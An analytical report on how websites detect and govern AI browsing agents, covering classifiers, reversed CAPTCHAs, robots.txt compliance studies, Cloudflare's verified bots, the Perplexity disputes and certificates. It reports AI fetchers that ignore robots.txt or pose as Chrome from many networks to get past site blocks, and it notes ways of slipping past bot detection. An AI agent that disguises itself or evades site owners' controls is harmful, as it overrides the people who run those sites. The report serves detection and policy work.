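Behaviour was the strongest signal in both studies that measured it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, people moved the mouse in continuous curves and typed with irregular pauses. Every agent's cursor jumped straight to the next target, and three agents pasted whole blocks of text into forms.

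A site would have to wait for this evidence. The combined classifier in *FP-Agent* needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. Detection at that speed may be soon enough to protect a checkout page, but an agent that only copies a price could leave after one request.

### Would the classifiers work on a real site?

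Near-perfect scores are less impressive when a classifier was trained on the same agents, running on the same machines, as those in the test. Fayolle and colleagues split their visits at random, so every agent in the test had also appeared in training. Kang and colleagues held back one visit per agent at a time and trained on the other 29. None of the three teams tested its classifier on an agent missing from the training data or on ordinary traffic from a working site.

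Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test when they trained their classifier on two of their three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and tested it on the third. The F1 score from behaviour alone fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser traits added, it stayed above 0.93. The classifier can't identify a new agent, although it might still detect that the visitor doesn't behave like a person.

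Agents' behaviour also changes over time. When Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent in spring, it pasted its text, but in the version of Kang and colleagues' study that used a newer model, it typed character by character. The teams may have tested different OpenAI products, but a site has to recognise them all, and a classifier trained to look for pasting would have lost one of its best clues.

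Attempts to evade detection have so far been clumsy. Some agents offer "stealth" modes, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these often made the agents easier to detect because the altered details contradicted each other. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person consistently across all the signals would take substantial resources, but they left testing against attackers who adapt to the detector to future work. This gap matters because prompt-injection defences also looked strong until researchers tailored attacks to them.

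Defences already in use did much worse than the classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues protected nine sites with widely used tools, including reCAPTCHA, Turnstile, Anubis and Prosopo's CAPTCHA, some alone and some in combination. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Sonnet 4.5, got through all nine. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents in *FP-Agent*, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, which was trained on all seven agents. Cloudflare's paid service also has more controls, but many small sites use the free version.

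### Agents on the user's own device

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome are harder to tell apart from a person than cloud agents are, because they run on the user's own computer. They share the user's connection and may use the same copy of Chrome, with the same fonts, screen and cookies. Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents often had the same TLS fingerprint as a person's browser. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's machines, and its TLS fingerprint alone identified it every time.

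The easiest agents to detect are mostly those that large companies run in the cloud, and these companies are also the most likely to cooperate with sites or sign their requests voluntarily. An abuser can use a local agent instead. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to an internet standards meeting, predicted that agents inside browsers and on people's own hardware would become common, and asked for an identification method that would also work for them.

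A local agent may also share a session with its user. Suppose the agent finds a water filter and fills in the address, and the user then checks the order and clicks "buy". A behavioural classifier would detect pasted text followed by ordinary mouse movements. If it had to label the whole session as either human or automated, the label would be wrong for part of the session.

### People who resemble software

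The behaviour used to detect agents is also normal for some people. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and screen reader and never move a mouse. Dictation software inserts whole phrases at once, and a password manager fills in a form without any keystrokes. The people in *FP-Agent* were all undergraduates, so the study provides little evidence about how often its classifier would mistake users of assistive software for agents.

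The test also can't rule out a fairly high error rate among people in general. The combined classifier correctly labelled all of the roughly 109 human visits in the test set, but even if the visits were independent, this result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.7%.

A much lower rate would still cause trouble, because people greatly outnumber agents on most sites. Suppose agents make 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 visits, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags one in 200 visits by people. About a third of the visits it flags, 495 of 1,495, would be human. The errors would probably fall unevenly, because someone whose screen reader triggers the classifier is likely to trigger it on every visit.

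Privacy tools cause a similar problem. Some browsers hide or falsify details such as fonts and screen size to prevent advertisers from tracking their users, but bot detectors look for mismatched details. People who delete their cookies also lose the history that helps them pass an invisible CAPTCHA. The site may then ask them to solve a puzzle, which blind users can't do if the puzzle is visual.

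Even people who pass give up some privacy, because the same data can identify them. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 150,000 users in which people lost about 80% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. Some of the anonymous tokens meant to replace CAPTCHAs are designed to avoid this loss of privacy.

### Automated visitors can be welcome

Sites use CAPTCHAs and browser fingerprints to detect whether a visitor is automated. For most of the web's history, that was a reasonable way to decide whether the visitor was welcome. A site could admit a few known search crawlers and block other bots, because hardly any customers sent software to shop for them.

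Suppose two people use Browser Use to buy concert tickets. One wants two seats for herself, and the other controls 50 accounts and plans to resell everything he buys. A perfect classifier would label every visit as Browser Use. With only that label, the site must either turn away the first buyer or sell to the reseller too. A hijacked agent is even harder to detect this way, because the attack doesn't change its software.

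Fingerprints could still help find the reseller if his 50 accounts shared an unusual combination of traits. But this works poorly on a cloud platform, where thousands of unrelated customers may use identical virtual machines.

CAPTCHAs can favour the wrong agents. A careful operator might program its agent to stop at a CAPTCHA and ask the user for help, because the test is meant for humans, while an abuser's agent will solve it. As agents get better at these puzzles, the test increasingly selects for operators willing to ignore its purpose.

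Google described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation, and concluded that they would need special treatment to succeed. It proposed letting sites tell a platform's customers apart by pseudonym and report bad interactions to the agent's operator. Both would be more useful than a better guess about whether the visitor is human, but they depend on the operator's cooperation.

### Proof-of-Agentness

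Some services are now meant for agents, but ordinary scripts can use the same interfaces. A script can submit junk almost for free, while running an agent means paying for a language model to read and respond. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a reversed CAPTCHA for such services, in which a visitor has to show that a language model is taking part. The aim is to keep scripts from filling queues and wasting the time or tokens of whoever has to read the submissions.

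Their test is a reading exercise. The server picks some facts at random, inserts them into a long report and asks a question about it. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report describes six substances, and the visitor has to say which of two receptors had the higher value on a certain measure. The two values are in different sentences, surrounded by irrelevant numbers. The server has the facts in a table, so it can work out the answer without a language model. It takes about a third of a millisecond to write the challenge and check the reply.

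Eight language models answered 96.5% of 100 such questions correctly, typically in one to six seconds. Two simple scripts that matched words and patterns got 21% and 4%. A person could also answer, but would need several minutes to read the report. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a visitor isn't human, and a shop with human customers would have no reason to give them the test.

A success rate of 21% is too high if visitors can try again, because the better script takes about three milliseconds per question and would pass after roughly five attempts on average. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple scripts can solve. A site could also limit attempts, but it would have to recognise visitors who come back under a new identity. Attackers who collect enough questions could learn the 40 report templates and write a better script, so the operator would have to keep replacing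 the templates.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, without giving them a test. They recorded 12 people, several agents and several scripts (some posing as agents) shopping on a test site. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks not seen in training. They recognised every human visit, and their only errors were confusing scripts with agents, but the human test data came from four people.

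An abuser who uses a language model passes the test as easily as an honest user's assistant, so the test's main effect is to add a small cost. The average challenge used 1,647 tokens, the units in which providers charge for a model's text. At $0.50 per million tokens, passing a million challenges would cost about $820. Xu and Li point out that a visitor could also use a model to pass once and then let a script do the rest. If each pass covered 100 submissions, a million junk submissions would cost about $8. A site could ask for proof more often, but honest agents would also have to pay more.

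## robots.txt and verified-bot lists

CAPTCHAs and fingerprinting target visitors that don't identify themselves. With robots.txt, a site's owner publishes rules and trusts bots to follow them and identify themselves honestly. Because some bots don't, companies such as Cloudflare also keep lists of bots that have proved their identity and behave acceptably.

### What a robots.txt file asks

Webmasters began using robots.txt in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of 12 million sites had such a file in July 2025. A shop's file might look like this:

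```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/help

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. This shop bans both from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own group.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler should fetch robots.txt first, find the group of rules with its name, and apply the longest rule that matches the page's address. Suppose the general group, which covers crawlers without their own group, disallows /checkout/ but allows /checkout/help. Most crawlers may then read the help page but nothing else under /checkout/. If Googlebot has its own group that doesn't mention /checkout/, it may fetch the checkout pages, which the owner probably didn't intend. A crawler may fetch anything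 that no rule disallows, or everything if the site has no robots.txt. If the server fails while sending the file, the crawler should assume that everything is off limits.

Compliance with the standard is voluntary because the crawler carries out all of these steps itself. The server sends the page to any client that requests it, including a crawler that never read the file or that calls itself Chrome. RFC 9309 states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. Chowdhury (2026) adds in *terms.txt* that a site can't use robots.txt to check whether a client calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot, or to permit one use of a page and refuse another.

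### How well crawlers obeyed in 2024 and 2025

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Duke University study of traffic to 36 websites over 40 days, during which the researchers tried four versions of robots.txt. The study followed 130 bots that identified themselves. The stricter the rules were, the less the bots obeyed them, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One plausible reason for the lower compliance is that a small restriction barely affects an operator, while a full ban denies it the content. The study's 130 bots don't include any that pose as browsers, so the results may well overstate how often bots comply.

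In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up their own sites to check which AI crawlers respected robots.txt, and got better results from the big companies. Seven of the eight crawlers they could judge did, including GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The exception was Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Smaller services did much worse. According to slides on the paper, only two of 21 crawlers belonging to third-party AI assistants even fetched the file.

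The same researchers surveyed 203 professional artists, a group with strong reasons to refuse AI crawlers, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they understood it, many wanted to use it, but most didn't trust AI companies to respect it.

*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues) examined 582,281 robots.txt files for rules about 18 bots connected with language models. About 7% of the files named at least one. Many of the rules undermined each other. In 5,880 cases, a site treated an AI company's own bot differently from CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a free archive that many AI developers train on. A site that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but allows CCBot achieves little if OpenAI can get the same text from the archive.

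Cui and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-User fetched pages on their own server that robots.txt disallowed, although OpenAI promised in its documentation at the time that the bot would obey. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' result. ChatGPT-User's behaviour may have changed between the two tests or depended on how the user asked. Either way, a site owner who relied on the earlier result would have been wrong later.

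### Which AI services read the file in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services questions about pages on two sites they controlled and recorded every request. They also had the server reply with code 429 ("too many requests") and a note asking the client to wait ten seconds. The table shows how the services behaved when called through their programming interfaces.

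| Company | Name the fetcher gave | Requests per question (median) | Requested robots.txt? | After a 429 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No | Did not retry |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | Did not retry |
| xAI | Safari or Chrome on a Mac | 6 | None that the researchers could link to it | Sent its usual overlapping requests |

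Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. The evidence is fairly strong for OpenAI, because its fetcher never read the file and its own documentation is consistent with this conclusion. The evidence is weaker for xAI, whose fetcher looks like an ordinary browser, so a request for robots.txt could have gone unrecognised. Because the test sites' robots.txt files allowed all crawlers, the experiment shows that Anthropic's fetcher reads the file but doesn't test whether it obeys a rule that denies access.

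They also report that no service acted on the request to wait. After a 429 error, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up instead of retrying, which relieves an overloaded server just as well. But when the server returned a different error with the same request to wait ten seconds, OpenAI retried too early.

xAI's fetcher is the hardest for a site to manage. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. A rule in robots.txt can't single it out because it gives no name of its own, and blocking its addresses runs into the problems that residential proxies cause for blocklists.

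Sites across the web report partial compliance too. PPC Land cites an August 2026 measurement by TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. TollBit found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed.

### Fetches made at a user's request

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. Its documentation now says that the rules "may not apply" because these fetches are initiated by a person rather than by an automatic crawler. Perplexity had already exempted its equivalent, Perplexity-User, according to Cui and colleagues. By contrast, PPC Land reports that in February 2026 Anthropic documented the separate roles of ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, which fetches pages for users, and committed to having all three follow robots.txt.

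The argument for exempting user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt is that they do the job of a browser. Nobody expects Chrome to read robots.txt before it opens a link. It seems odd that a user who could open and read a page herself should need the site's permission to have software read it to her. RFC 9309 leaves some room for this view because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and does not address fetches that a user triggers.

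The argument against treating a fetcher like a browser is that a browser shows the page to a person, while a fetcher passes it to a model. That matters to a site that depends on advertising. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary in Google clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. Server load is also growing quickly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a single question could set off 10 to 40 fetches. Anthropic's policy lets a site owner refuse these fetches but allow the crawler that builds the search index, or the reverse.

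Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept the pages they fetched and used them to answer other customers' questions, for about half an hour at OpenAI and for a day or more at the other two. This counts against the comparison with a browser, which doesn't show one person's downloaded pages to strangers. It is closer to what a search engine does with its index. The exemption is most convincing when a user names one page and the service reads it once for that user, and much less so when the software chooses 30 pages and stores them for everyone.

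Neither policy settles what local agents should do. Claude for Chrome is not one of the three crawlers in Anthropic's commitment, and it works inside the user's browser, so a site has no separate name to list in robots.txt.

Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt publishers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

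### What Verified status means

Site owners can't easily test every crawler themselves, so many leave the job to Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires each bot on its list to identify itself honestly, through a cryptographic signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable user-agent string, or a DNS record that ties its address to its operator. The bot must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable, and not attack sites or evade site owners' preferences.

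Bot operators apply through an online form. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes how they can track the application and declare how their bots use content. Approved bots appear in BotBase, Cloudflare's directory, with labels such as Search, Training, Agent (software that visits a page on a person's behalf) and Transact (checkouts). Since July 2026, BotBase has separated direct bots, which only their operator can send out, from intermediaries, which many users can direct. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting every user behind it.

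For years, Cloudflare's default settings let Verified bots through. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) now gives all customers separate controls for search, agent and training bots. Bot Preference Sync, which PPC Land describes, copies those choices into the site's robots.txt and updates the names as new bots join a category. Cloudflare introduced it because some crawlers used mismatches between the file and the site's actual blocking as an excuse to ignore the file. With the two matched, Cloudflare blocks the bots that robots.txt asks to stay away, provided they give their real names.

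Cloudflare can remove a bot from its verified-bot list if, for example, the bot's traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, an attacker has taken over its addresses, or the service has unpatched vulnerabilities. Read literally, the last condition could exclude nearly every AI agent, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Cloudflare presumably reads it more narrowly.

### The removal of Perplexity

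In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had disallowed its crawlers and blocked them. Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. The answers contained details from the pages. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests arrived from other networks, labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare called this incompatible with the web's norms and added rules to its security products to block the undeclared crawler.

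Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. Cloudflare had put the disguised traffic at three to six million requests a day. Perplexity said that most of it came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, and that it does not store the page or train on it.

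Perplexity may be right about the volume, which is hard to attribute from outside, but that wouldn't explain how it answered questions about the test domains. Its argument about users is more serious, because Cloudflare's test questions were user requests, and RFC 9309 doesn't clearly cover those. That still doesn't justify disguising the fetcher. An operator that believes robots.txt doesn't apply to its fetcher can still send it under its own name, as OpenAI does, so that a site that disagrees can block it.

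### Trust bands

The removal was a single decision made after complaints. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare outlined a system that monitors Verified bots continuously. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, explains that it checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and slows down after a 429 response. Cloudflare will use these observations to assign each bot a trust band, a range that shows how consistently it has respected sites' preferences, and will show the behaviour behind the assessment. It plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot's band can drop before they treat its traffic differently. Cloudflare already runs the system internally but has set no date for the customer controls.

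Cloudflare distinguishes risk, the chance that a particular request is harmful, from trust, which builds up through repeated behaviour. A bot should lose its trusted status for ignoring the rules for months, but not for misbehaving for an hour.

This is a better basis for reputation than the customer ratings that flood open registries such as ERC-8004. Cloudflare sees the requests itself, so nobody can buy good reviews, and an operator can't easily drop a bad record because it would have to pass verification again under a new name. But Cloudflare still has to settle the disputed question of whether fetching a page at a user's request counts as crawling. If it does, ChatGPT-User should score badly for conduct that OpenAI openly documents. If Cloudflare exempts these fetches, site owners will learn little from the bands about the agents they most need to judge.

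### Fraud at a polite pace

Both signals measure harms that crawlers cause, such as overloaded servers and unwanted copying. A fraudulent purchase can happen without either. Suppose one platform's agents make a million requests a day, and criminals use the platform to place 200 orders with stolen cards, at ten requests per order. The agents send those 2,000 requests several seconds apart, only to pages that the shop's robots.txt allows, and the shop never needs to send a 429. The platform has a perfect compliance record for all million requests, including the 2,000 used for fraud.

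The record would be just as clean if an agent were hijacked, booked all of a restaurant's tables under false names, or posted fake reviews one at a time.

The shop could disallow /checkout/, but then agents that obey robots.txt couldn't buy anything for honest users either. It could instead slow down the whole platform, but that would also slow down everyone else using it. To act on fraud, Cloudflare would need shops to report disputed payments, and it would need to know which user was behind each order. It is experimenting with a header that lets an intermediary pass on information about the end user, so that a site can apply its rules to the responsible party. This depends on the intermediary telling the truth, though a Verified operator would risk losing its listing if it lied.

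### One company as gatekeeper

A different complaint is that the list excludes small agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signed requests are a good idea, but objects that Cloudflare decides whose signatures are widely accepted. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. One version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* set the minimum at more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. A personal agent that opens 50 pages a day could never meet that minimum, however well it behaves.

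Chowdhury objects that a publisher can enforce its terms only by sending its traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, while one that runs its own server "gets a text file". Cloudflare's defaults therefore influence a large part of the web, and they can change quickly. In July 2026, the company announced that from 15 September it would block training and agent crawlers on new domains' pages that carry advertising. PPC Land reports that in August Cloudflare announced that new customers who say they earn money from advertising would start with training disallowed, and that others would start with no restrictions. Cloudflare also sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in how sites see bots.

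Part of the reply is that somebody has to vet the bots. Agent Community concedes that manual checks and traffic minimums keep the badge trustworthy, and an open list would fill with Sybils. Site owners also choose Cloudflare and can override its settings, much as mail providers choose their blocklists. Cloudflare's own answer, in *Control starts with Transparency*, is to make bot identities publicly checkable. It compares this to the public logs of website certificates, where outsiders can spot a certificate that should not exist.

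Public records would help outsiders notice an unfair decision, but an operator that Cloudflare turns away would still have nobody else to appeal to. The neutral directory that Agent Community proposes would address that better, but somebody would have to pay for the vetting, and sites would have to trust the new directory as much as they trust Cloudflare's. Leaving Cloudflare is also harder for a site than switching blocklists was for mail providers, because the site has to replace much more than a list.

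### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that can't detect an unwanted agent can ask a court to keep it out. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, whose assistant shops in users' own Amazon accounts. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

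On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission whether or not the account holders had given theirs. The appeals court soon suspended the injunction.

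On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. It held that when the assistant performs a task on Amazon, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. On that reasoning, Perplexity doesn't access the computers, so it can't be accessing them without authorisation. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

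Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

For now, a US site can't count on anti-hacking law to back up its refusal of an agent that works in a customer's browser. Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principle about agents or about liability under other laws. The case concerned an assistant that the user directs from a browser on their own machine. An agent such as Muse sends requests from its operator's computers, so a court might find it harder to say that only the user is accessing the site. The decision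 also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet, and Amazon may still try to detect and block it, although that is difficult with local agents.

The court's reasoning resembles OpenAI's argument about robots.txt, since both treat the agent's actions as the user's own. But if the user is the one shopping, a site may argue that the user is also responsible for the agent's mistakes.

### The terms.txt proposal

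Chowdhury proposes replacing the requests in robots.txt with terms that a site's server can enforce. A site would publish a terms.txt file with separate rules for each part of the site and each purpose of access. For example, the site might let search crawlers and agents read its articles for free, charge $0.002 per request for AI training, and prohibit training on its subscriber pages.

A visiting agent would sign its request, which would state its purpose. If needed, it would attach a payment voucher or a token showing that its user has a subscription. The token would carry a pseudonym, so the site could tell that the user subscribes without learning who they are. The server would check the request and any attachment against its terms, then send the page with a signed receipt, state a price, or refuse. In Chowdhury's tests, the checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request.

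The proposal is a design with a working prototype by one independent researcher, and it would need both sites and agent operators to adopt it. Chowdhury acknowledges that a signature proves that an operator declared a purpose, but not that the declaration is true. If an operator says it wants a page for search and trains on it instead, the site has signed evidence of the lie and can stop dealing with that operator, but it can't get the page back. Chowdhury also acknowledges that the system can't force anyone to sign. A scraper that poses as a person could still copy every page the site shows to unsigned visitors, and most sites have to show those visitors nearly everything because human customers don't sign their requests.

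## Certificate authorities and agent name registries

Both robots.txt and Cloudflare's list of verified bots depend on a bot giving its real name. Websites faced the same problem of impersonation in the 1990s, because anyone who controls part of a network can answer a browser's request and pretend to be a bank's website. The solution was for organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) to issue certificates, which are signed statements that tie a public key to a domain name. Several groups now want to extend this system to AI agents, and others want to build new registries for them.

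### How a site gets a certificate

Suppose the shop that sells water filters owns filters.example and wants a certificate for it. Software at the shop and the CA can complete the whole process in under a minute.

1. The shop's server creates a private key and a public key, and sends the CA the public key and the domain name.
2. The CA replies with a random string. The server has to publish the string at a set address on filters.example or in the domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
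3. The CA finds the string and sends a draft of the certificate to public logs. Anyone can read these logs, and their operators can't change or delete an entry without leaving evidence. Each log returns a signed receipt.
4. The CA signs the final certificate, which contains the domain name, the public key, an expiry date and the receipts.

When a customer opens the shop's site, the server sends the certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. The browser then follows a chain of signatures.

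```
filters.example             signed with the CA's intermediate key
Intermediate certificate    signed with the CA's root key
Root certificate            on the browser's list of trusted roots
```

CAs keep their root keys offline and use intermediate keys for daily work, so a break-in is less likely to expose the root. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) traces this design to early certificate standards and to Netscape's first encrypted connections in 1995. Google proposed certificate logs in 2012, and Chrome and Safari now reject certificates that lack proof of logging.

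A certificate stops being valid when it expires or when the CA revokes it. The longest permitted lifetime has been 200 days since March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to Encryption Consulting. A CA revokes a certificate if, for example, someone has stolen its private key. The CA then adds the certificate to a public list or reports the revocation when a browser checks the certificate's status. But browsers have usually loaded the page when they received no reply, so an attacker who controls the connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check.

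### DigiNotar and the power of browser makers

Any CA that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless CA endangers every site. In the summer of 2011, intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued themselves certificates for domains including Google's, Facebook's and Microsoft's. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report* (2011), DigiNotar detected 128 fraudulent certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them immediately. It revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. DigiNotar did not announce the breach, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the damage.

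DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. Attackers used it to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, DigiNotar received requests to check this certificate from about 300,000 IP addresses between 4 August and 29 August, when it revoked the certificate. More than 99% of the addresses were in Iran. The intruders had also deleted parts of DigiNotar's logs, so the company did not know which certificates it had issued and couldn't revoke them all.

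Browser makers stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including those of honest customers. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists 531 fraudulent certificates and records that the company went bankrupt.

The threat of losing browsers' trust disciplines certificate authorities (CAs). Their customers, site owners, mostly want a certificate that works and have little reason to pay for careful checks. But a CA that the main browsers don't trust has almost nothing to sell to a public website. In 2018, Chrome removed its trust in the old infrastructure of Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. It stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust in late 2024, and from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after 31 July 2025.

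Browser vendors now respond to CA failures much faster than they used to. According to Zeltser, a researcher reported in October 2026 that anyone could recover the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. Google and Mozilla blocked the intermediates within hours and then removed the root above them. Five days after the report, eMudhra announced it would leave the global business. The logs also limited the danger, because they contained no certificates from these intermediates and Chrome would have rejected a forged certificate that wasn't logged.

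But logs only help if somebody reads them. In September 2025, an outside researcher found that the Croatian CA Fina had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. Cloudflare's alerts had missed them.

### Valid certificates on fraudulent sites

Browser makers punish CAs for certifying the wrong party, breaking the rules or losing control of their keys, but not for giving a fraudster a certificate for a domain the fraudster controls, because that certificate is correct.

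The security company PhishLabs found that 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the last quarter of 2020, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. The figure counts encrypted sites rather than valid certificates, but most of these sites probably had valid ones, because browsers show a full-page warning when a certificate is invalid. In 2023, Google wrote in *An Update on the Lock Icon* that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. Google replaced the lock in Chrome's address bar that year, partly because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy.

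Agents could make the same mistake with more money at stake. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a certificate for it. The certificate passes every check because a basic certificate shows only that someone controls the domain. Some CAs also issue certificates that verify the legal organisation behind a site, but Courtney and colleagues note that agents' endpoints rarely use them.

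A certificate with the right name on it can also accompany something harmful. Software publishers sign their programs with similar certificates, and Zeltser recalls that in 2020 attackers got into the systems SolarWinds used to build its software. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its own legitimate certificate and distributed it to 18,000 customers. A hijacked agent poses much the same problem, because its operator's key is genuine and the attack happens after any checks.

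### Agents are usually clients

Web certificates mostly identify the server. When an agent buys a water filter online, the shop is the server and the agent is the client, so the agent can check the shop's certificate, but the shop learns nothing about the agent from it.

The encryption protocol also lets the server ask the client for a certificate, which is called mutual TLS. Companies use it between their own systems, and some mail and chat servers have used it to authenticate each other. Each certificate lists its permitted uses. Until recently, a public CA could issue one certificate for both "server authentication" and "client authentication", and many certificates listed both.

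Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every certificate authority (CA) on Chrome's list of trusted roots to stop using those roots to issue certificates for anything other than server authentication. Intermediate certificates that a CA has disclosed since 15 June 2026 may be for server authentication only. From 15 March 2027, the same limit will apply to every new site certificate issued under those roots. Chrome will stop accepting new certificates from the offending part of a CA's system 90 days after Google detects a violation.

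The policy doesn't forbid client certificates, and a CA can still issue them under a separate root that Chrome does not list. But Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates for free, announced in *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) that it would stop issuing client certificates entirely. Its last date for issuing them was 8 July 2026. Let's Encrypt argues that a private CA suits many of these uses better. An organisation runs a private CA for itself, and other parties have to install its root by hand. That works for a company and its suppliers, but a shop that wants to recognise visiting agents would have to decide which private roots to install.

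Client certificates would have suited agents poorly even without the new rules. If Meta's platform presented one, the shop would know that Meta sent the request but not which user was behind it. If an agent ran on a million users' own computers, its operator would have to issue a million separate certificates, because any user could extract a shared private key and pose as the operator. Operators can avoid client certificates by signing each request with a private key and publishing the matching public key on their domain.

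Some agents are servers, such as the supplier's invoicing agent, which waits for others to contact it. Ordinary web certificates already work for these.

### Half a million requests in six days

Since 15 January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered all its users what it calls six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (2026). An agent that makes one request a second could make 576,000 requests before such a certificate expires, compared with about 4.1 million for a 47-day certificate.

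Short certificate lifetimes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen key, and they are a big improvement on lifetimes of a year or more. But waiting for a certificate to expire is far too slow a way to stop an agent that is spending somebody's money.

Revocation is faster, but it can't begin until somebody notices the problem. Suppose an agent making one request per second misbehaves for an hour before anyone notices, and revocation then takes five minutes to reach every site. The agent makes 3,900 requests in that time. Cutting revocation to one second lowers the total to 3,601, only 8% fewer. DigiNotar took 25 days to revoke the Google certificate after its first recorded use, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone detected the problem.

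Revoking a certificate is the wrong remedy for a hijacked agent. The certificate is still accurate, and if the whole platform shares it, revoking it shuts out every other user. The operator can stop the hijacked agent much faster by ending its session.

### The case for a new architecture

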